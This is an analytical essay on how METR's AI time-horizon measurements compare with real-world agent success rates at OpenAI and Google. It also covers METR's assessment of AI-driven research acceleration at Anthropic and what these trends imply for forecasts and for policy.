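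METR also repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects with estimates of how long each would take a person. Horizons grew exponentially there too, and faster than on METR's own tasks. METR suspected that the estimates were too short for the easier problems, which would make early models look weaker than they were and the growth look too fast. The problems are more realistic than METR's, but answers are still graded automatically.

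### Code that passes its tests, and developers who use AI

Automatic tests can accept work that a project's maintainers would reject. METR reported in a March 2026 note that many code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be merged into the project's main version.

The effect on a time horizon depends on how often reviewers reject work that passes the tests. If they reject a third of it, whatever the length of the task, an agent has to pass the tests 75% of the time to produce acceptable work half the time. With β = 1 in METR's formula, its horizon for acceptable work is a third of its measured one. If the rejection rate stays at a third as agents improve, the trend for acceptable work has the same slope as the measured trend and lags it by 1.6 doublings. If reviewers reject half, the agent has no 50% horizon, since even perfect test results would yield acceptable work only 50% of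 the time.

METR ran a randomized trial that compared how long experienced open-source developers took with and without AI tools. Measuring time avoided the question of what counts as success. The tools of early 2025 slowed the developers down, even though the best models at the time had horizons of about an hour. One likely reason is that people who know a project work much faster than the outsiders whose times METR used to measure horizons, so AI has less time to save them.

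By February 2026 the evidence had changed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes new data suggesting that more recent models speed developers up materially. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help with them, so METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than the raw data show. Many developers also now run several agents at once. If someone supervises three agents on three tasks for an hour, the recorded time is an hour for each task, though the person spent only 20 minutes on each.

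For these reasons METR now considers the trial design unreliable and has been exploring alternatives, such as using software to analyze transcripts of coding agents' sessions. The trials show that AI became more useful in real software work as horizons rose, but they don't show how quickly its usefulness grew.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's internal data come closer to a time horizon for real work. The company estimates how long each of its researchers' requests would take a person, then counts how often its agents succeed. According to OpenAI, success without help rose as follows between March and October 2026:

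| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents therefore failed at more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, at a time when METR put the best models' 50% horizon at about 40 hours. Success rates also vary widely with the kind of work, from the 79% for monitoring training runs to the 25% for writing code to run models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for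 research infrastructure.

According to OpenAI's September report, an AI agent reviews the work and classifies each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI leaves out the cases where the outcome is uncertain. The excluded cases may well include much of the work that is hardest to judge. If so, OpenAI's data lean toward checkable tasks, as METR's do, though less strongly.

OpenAI's bar is stricter than METR's in another way. A METR task comes with complete instructions, while a researcher at OpenAI can send a short request and correct the agent as it goes. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, when 35% of these tasks succeeded without intervention, agents completed more than 70% of them, counting successes with human help.

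That may explain why researchers value agents that fail so often. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But researchers also complained of low-quality output that they had to review closely before using it at scale. The company that published all these figures also sells the agents.

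### Naam's comparison

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, combines OpenAI's data with a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released its Gemini Argon model. He calculates the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time in each company's own work:

| | 80% horizon in real work | Estimate from benchmarks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | About 9 hours | 33 times |
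| Google | 9 minutes | About 6 hours | 41 times |

Naam derives the benchmark estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR measurements, using a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. For OpenAI, the result agrees with METR's November update, since a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the usual fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons imply an 80% horizon of about eight hours.

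Naam concludes that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are "badly misleading" about what AI can do now and how fast it will improve. He says the original AI 2027 scenario is too high by a factor of more than 100, though he notes that METR and the AI 2027 writers both expected some gap between benchmarks and real work. He accepts that exponential growth would close even a 100-fold gap in seven doublings, so he puts more weight on his claim that the gap is growing. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

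### How much of the gap comes from the clock

METR's scale is based on how long tasks take outsiders, who took five to 18 times as long as METR's own staff on problems from METR's code. OpenAI's scale is based on estimates. If those estimates are for researchers who already know the project, a two-hour task on OpenAI's scale could be a ten- to 36-hour task on METR's.

Dividing Naam's 33-fold gap by a factor of five to 18 leaves a gap of about two to seven times. Naam mentions this factor, puts it at up to ten, and replies that the gap is larger. He is right that some gap remains, but it is small enough for messiness, missing context and stricter standards to explain.

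Estimates of human time can also go wrong in ways that measured times don't, and METR relies on estimates for most of its longest tasks too. The task lengths on both sides of Naam's comparison are therefore uncertain, and a fourfold error in each could shrink a 33-fold gap to about twofold or widen it to about 500-fold.

Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for failures in the agents' tools, so Google's nine minutes may not be comparable. He says the adjustment changes none of his main conclusions, but an 80% horizon can be quite sensitive to such corrections. If 10% of the requests at OpenAI were impossible for anyone, the October success rates on the possible ones would be 51% and 39%, not 46% and 35%. Extending those rates to shorter tasks with METR's formula would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26. If 20% were impossible,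 even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80% of all requests.

How much to adjust depends on why the agents failed. Failing at an impossible task shouldn't count against an agent, but guessing wrong about an ambiguous request should, because part of the job is asking what was meant.

### Whether the gap is widening

Google published figures for only one period, so the claim that the gap is widening rests on OpenAI's data. As a rough check, the next table converts the rates in OpenAI's November report into horizons with METR's formula, treating the two-to-four-hour tasks as 2.8 hours long and the four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7 hours long. One version of the calculation lets β, the steepness of the curve, differ between March and October, and the other uses the same β for both months.

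| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different β, 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Different β, 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Same β, 50% horizon | 37 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 3.5 months |
| Same β, 80% horizon | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

If β varies from month to month, the 80% horizon hardly grows, as Naam says. If β stays the same, the horizon doubles every three and a half months, about as fast as METR's horizons have since early 2025. Both results come from the same success rates. Those rates are all far below 80%, so the 80% horizon has to be extrapolated to much shorter tasks, and the extrapolation depends on β.

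Naam could test his reading better with the other task lengths in OpenAI's charts. If success on short tasks did stall, his reading is right. Barry's analysis for METR favors using one β, but he studied METR's tidy tasks. Short jobs in a company may fail for reasons that better models don't remove, such as a vague request or a broken tool. In that case, the 80% horizon would stall even while the models improved quickly at everything else.

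At 50% success, the gap is about half the one Naam finds at 80%. METR's 40 hours is 16 to 18 times OpenAI's October figure in the table. OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled every three and a half to five months, depending on the method, so at this success rate the horizon on real work at OpenAI has grown about as fast as the benchmark trend, or somewhat slower.

The mix of tasks could distort this result, because researchers choose what to give the agents. OpenAI reported in September that between January and August agent use grew notably for technical help and for monitoring training runs, the two kinds of work in which agents now succeed most often. If agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks throughout, and monitoring rose from a fifth of these requests to three-fifths, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. Real progress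 would then be slower than OpenAI's rates suggest, which would support Naam's case. But researchers also began to delegate higher-level and longer tasks, and if requests of the same length became harder, the rates would understate progress.

Another problem is that the period Naam chose, June to October, was an unusual time to measure a trend. OpenAI restricted its research systems in July and August, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face, and agents with fewer permissions may fail more often, though nobody has shown that this lowered the success rates. The period is also so short that a horizon doubling every 104 days would grow only 2.3-fold. A change of method could hide or create a difference of that size, and Naam notes that OpenAI updated its methodology between the September and November reports.

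OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by giving each new model the same set of past requests, with a record of how long each one took people who knew the project. The mix of tasks would then stay constant, and METR could run the same models on its own tasks for comparison.

A constant 33-fold gap equals five doublings. It would delay any date on the 80% chart by about 17 months if horizons double every 104 days, or by about three years if they double every seven months. If the gap is widening, the delay grows over time. The next table shows when AI would reach 80% success on month-long tasks in real research work, which is 9.3 doublings from Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026.

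| Doubling time in real work | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 104 days, as on METR's tasks since early 2025 | 32 months | Mid-2029 |
| 7 months, as on METR's tasks since 2019 | 65 months | Early 2032 |
| 19 months, the slowest rate in the previous table | 15 years | 2041 |

If the recent rate continued, models would reach 80% success on month-long tasks like METR's around the end of 2027. Someone who accepts Naam's 33-fold gap but not his claim that it is widening would put that date about a year and a half later.

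## Whether a rising horizon is a reason to act soon

If the trend since early 2025 continues and carries over to real work, AI will be able to do month-long software tasks from about spring 2027. That would not settle when AI could run its own development, or what anyone should do about it.

### From long horizons to automated research

The AI Futures Project has a model that uses the trend to estimate when the first "Automated Coder", an AI that could take over the programming at an AI company, will arrive. The model needs two numbers that METR's chart doesn't supply, including the horizon such an AI would have. Guesses for that horizon range from months to 1,200 years, the upper end of Eli Lifland's 80% interval.

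The other number is how fast horizons will grow until then. The group assumes that growth will speed up, since steady doubling never reaches an infinite horizon. Kwa calls this a good argument in his January 2026 note for METR, but adds that there is little data on how sharply growth will speed up. Changing one parameter, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", can move the model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

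A simpler calculation shows how this happens. The next table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 and a first doubling that takes 104 days. In its three scenarios, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

| Horizon an Automated Coder needs | 10% less time | Same time | 10% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year | December 2027 | April 2028 | September 2028 |
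| Ten working years | May 2028 | March 2029 | July 2030 |
| 1,200 working years | December 2028 | March 2031 | October 2036 |

If the next doubling takes 104 days and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 104 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,040 days, so the horizon becomes infinite in July 2029. This growth assumption hardly changes the expected date of an Automated Coder if it needs a one-year horizon, but changes it by almost eight years if it needs a 1,200-year horizon. Someone who accepts METR's trend can therefore expect automated coding in one year or in ten, depending on the growth assumption and the horizon required.

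In July, Kwa (2026) estimated researchers' productivity another way, starting from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every economic model he tried implies that coding agents make a researcher more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Doubling each researcher's output also wouldn't double a company's progress if the researchers had to share the same computers for experiments.

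### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's chart is a slow way to find out whether AI is speeding up AI research. In a July note, METR (2026) calls faster growth in time horizons a "lagging metric" because it appears only after a company has built the better models. Researchers would also have to separate AI's contribution to that growth from the contributions of human researchers and computing power.

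In August 2026 METR got a chance to look for the speed-up directly. It spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, including test scores for unreleased models, computing use and staff numbers, and interviewed about 15 key employees. METR published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR estimates that AI progress has sped up twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Its main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the estimate also draws on non-public evidence. According to findings quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If safeguards take three years to build, AI would progress as much in that time as it would have in about six years at the old pace, or in four to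 nine years across METR's range.

Someone watching only released models could have missed this, because the estimate includes three unreleased models that, according to The Indian Express, finished training between July and October. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

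The investigation bears on urgency more directly than the chart because METR also examined what caused the speed-up and attributed about 80% of it to AI. Rodriguez explains in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it lasted. The speed-up also began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours at a stretch. One researcher told METR that Anthropic had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

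Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and METR says that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse.

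The redactions may well slow Anthropic's competitors, but they also leave anyone who acts on the 80% figure relying on METR's judgment. That trust has some basis, since METR takes no payment from the companies and publicly contradicted its host, Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's August risk report "understates the level of acceleration".

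The disagreement over that report was about a limit Anthropic had set for itself. Anthropic planned to have much stronger security and internal monitoring in place if AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said that the speed-up was less than twofold. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

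The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the measurement could not show which side of the line Anthropic was on. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the line and is evaluating what that implies.

Several forecasters brought their dates forward after reading METR's report. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He now calls the report a big update toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within one to two years. His colleague Buck Shlegeris sees about a one-in-three chance that AI companies will build it within the next year. Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that AI will be close to fully automating the company's research by the end of 2027.

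These people already worried about AI risk, and none of them could see the redacted evidence. But Greenblatt had made a specific prediction that turned out too low, so his change of mind is more informative than agreement from someone who had always expected a large speed-up.

### Disputes over the speed-up

Rodriguez thinks the strongest objection comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, Ord reads the scores as a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Shlegeris replies that the scores are only the part of METR's case that Anthropic left unredacted. This is a fair answer to Ord, but it relies on evidence readers can't examine.

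Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones. METR says the company may have been catching up, or its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

Imas and Garicano, the economists who trace much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, leave open how much of it came from AI, according to Naam. Imas is well placed to study the question but is not neutral. In *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel introduces him as a professor at the University of Chicago and the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main competitors.

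Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a related argument that readers can follow step by step. METR ruled out computing power for training the models, but companies also use computers to test research ideas. Tadepalli borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the amount of research labor. If R&D compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If R&D compute also doubles, progress doubles. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get more done has strong reason to buy them more compute, and that counting that extra compute reduces AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli had earlier checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced by it.

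How much of the extra computing power to credit to AI is partly a matter of convention, since AI may be the reason it was worth buying. The answer still affects policy, because governments could slow research by limiting R&D compute if faster research depends on more chips. Tadepalli thinks his analysis favors such limits, which would do much less if AI labor alone were enough to speed up research.

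The largest disagreement is about whether faster AI progress will keep speeding itself up. Rodriguez describes how two years of progress in one year could become two years in six months, then in three months, then in six weeks. For that to happen, each improvement in AI must speed up research more than the growing difficulty of finding good ideas slows it down. METR found no strong diminishing returns, and no shortage of chips, data or algorithmic ideas that would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in its conclusion. There is much better evidence for a one-time doubling of the pace than for continued acceleration.

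### Opposite policies from the same trend

People who agree that AI is improving rapidly still recommend different things. Amodei wants companies to slow down, and Mowshowitz raises the possibility of stopping them altogether. The Indian Express lists President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, among those who disagreed with Amodei's call. Rapid progress can support their side too, since a country that pauses for a year falls further behind when AI is improving quickly.

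McCandlish draws a more modest conclusion, that outside evaluators need better access to the companies. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the unredacted report and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's essay on a possible pause, said in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that AI will keep improving very fast but will spread through the economy more slowly. Anthropic has published a tool for exploring how AI might affect the economy. In its most extreme scenario, the economy grows more than seven times as fast as now, nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI, and fewer than half of them find new ones. Anthropic doesn't predict which scenario will happen. Clark said that growth on this scale would give governments new options and that they should "get ready to spend".

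| Policy | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| Slow or stop development | The extra time makes AI safer, and rivals verifiably slow down too |
| Keep racing | Rivals won't slow down, an early lead lasts, and the leader can control AI that it develops at full speed |
| Build the capacity to test and oversee AI | Officials act on what evaluators find before it is out of date |
| Prepare workers | Employers adopt AI quickly and use it to replace people more than to help them |

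METR's trend is not evidence for any claim in the right-hand column. Some of these claims also conflict. Amodei's plan needs rivals who will cooperate, while the case for racing assumes that they won't, and nobody can settle that disagreement by measuring AI models. Preparing workers is the least urgent of the four if Clark is right about slow adoption, because people would have years to adjust after AI became able to do their jobs. There would be no such delay before AI could be misused inside the companies that build it, so a safeguard against that is more urgent.

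### What happens to the argument if the trend bends

An argument that rests on a rising line gets weaker when the line flattens, even if the danger doesn't. Growth could slow simply because companies can't keep buying computing power at the current rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this. The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by *A*, a measure of how efficiently algorithms use it, and *A* improves according to

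dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here *E* is the computing power used for research on algorithms, λ sets how much it helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E*. If companies halved the growth rates of both research and training compute, the growth rate of the whole product would eventually halve. If each doubling of the horizon takes the same proportional increase in this product, a doubling time of 104 days would then become 208 days, close to METR's original seven months.

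This model leaves out AI's own contribution to research, which might offset some of the slowdown. It still shows that the trend could slow for reasons unrelated to safety. A slowdown would give people more time to prepare, but critics could fairly say the advocates' dates had been wrong.

METR's chart can also appear to flatten, or stop producing usable measurements, when its tasks become too easy for new models. This happened between May and November 2026, so the people who most wanted to cite the chart as a warning had no reliable new data point.

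The record of AI 2027 shows how relying on horizons alone can mislead. According to Naam, the scenario originally forecast that AI would by about now do tasks that take people months, while METR's November estimate for the best models is about a week. The forecast was therefore too fast on horizons. But Rodriguez points out that the scenario did not forecast a doubling in the speed of AI research until early 2027, so on that measure events are a few months ahead of it. Someone who judged the scenario by horizons would dismiss it just as its central mechanism, faster AI research, began to appear.

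Failed predictions can also undermine later warnings. Safety advocates will want officials to listen to several warnings over many years, and officials who remember a wrong date have a reason to ignore the next warning. Second Thoughts criticized the misreading of METR's study as proof of AGI within five years. Advocates who let readers believe this gained attention at the time, but they became responsible for defending a forecast that METR had never made.

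### Acting without knowing the date

The usual reply is that nobody needs to be confident of fast progress to start work on safeguards that take years. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and takes three years to build, and not having it when dangerous AI arrives would cost $100 billion. Starting now is worthwhile if the chance of needing it within three years is above 1%. If governments would build it eventually anyway, the required probability is lower, because starting early only brings the spending forward.

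Few people who have looked at the evidence would put the chance of very fast progress below 1%, so the reply works well for measures like better security against theft, outside testing and research on controlling AI. These are fairly cheap and would be useful even if progress slowed. The reply works less well for a long halt. If halting development cost $50 billion and prevented the same $100 billion loss, it would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 50%. Advocates of a halt usually think the possible loss is vastly larger, up to human extinction, so their case depends more on the size of the harm than on the growth of time horizons.

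People can also use a small probability of an enormous loss to justify almost any policy. A supporter of racing could say that even a 1% chance of a hostile government building superintelligence first is intolerable. Both sides then need evidence about institutions and rivals to show that their policy would reduce the risk they fear without increasing the risk the other side fears.

Waiting for clearer evidence also has a downside, because the clearest evidence comes late. Anthropic announced that its research had passed the threshold at which it had planned to have stronger protections, while it was still working out what to do. If those protections take years to build, the company needed to start well before any measurement showed that it had reached the threshold.

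Advocates could protect their credibility by saying in advance what would change their minds. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, a doubling time of 104 days implies a horizon of about 450 hours a year later, while a doubling time of seven months implies about 130. The difference is larger than the usual error in METR's estimates, so a result near 130 hours should persuade them to push their dates back. To measure a horizon of 450 hours, METR would need tasks that take people nearly three months of full-time work, and the models may outgrow its task set again before it has them.
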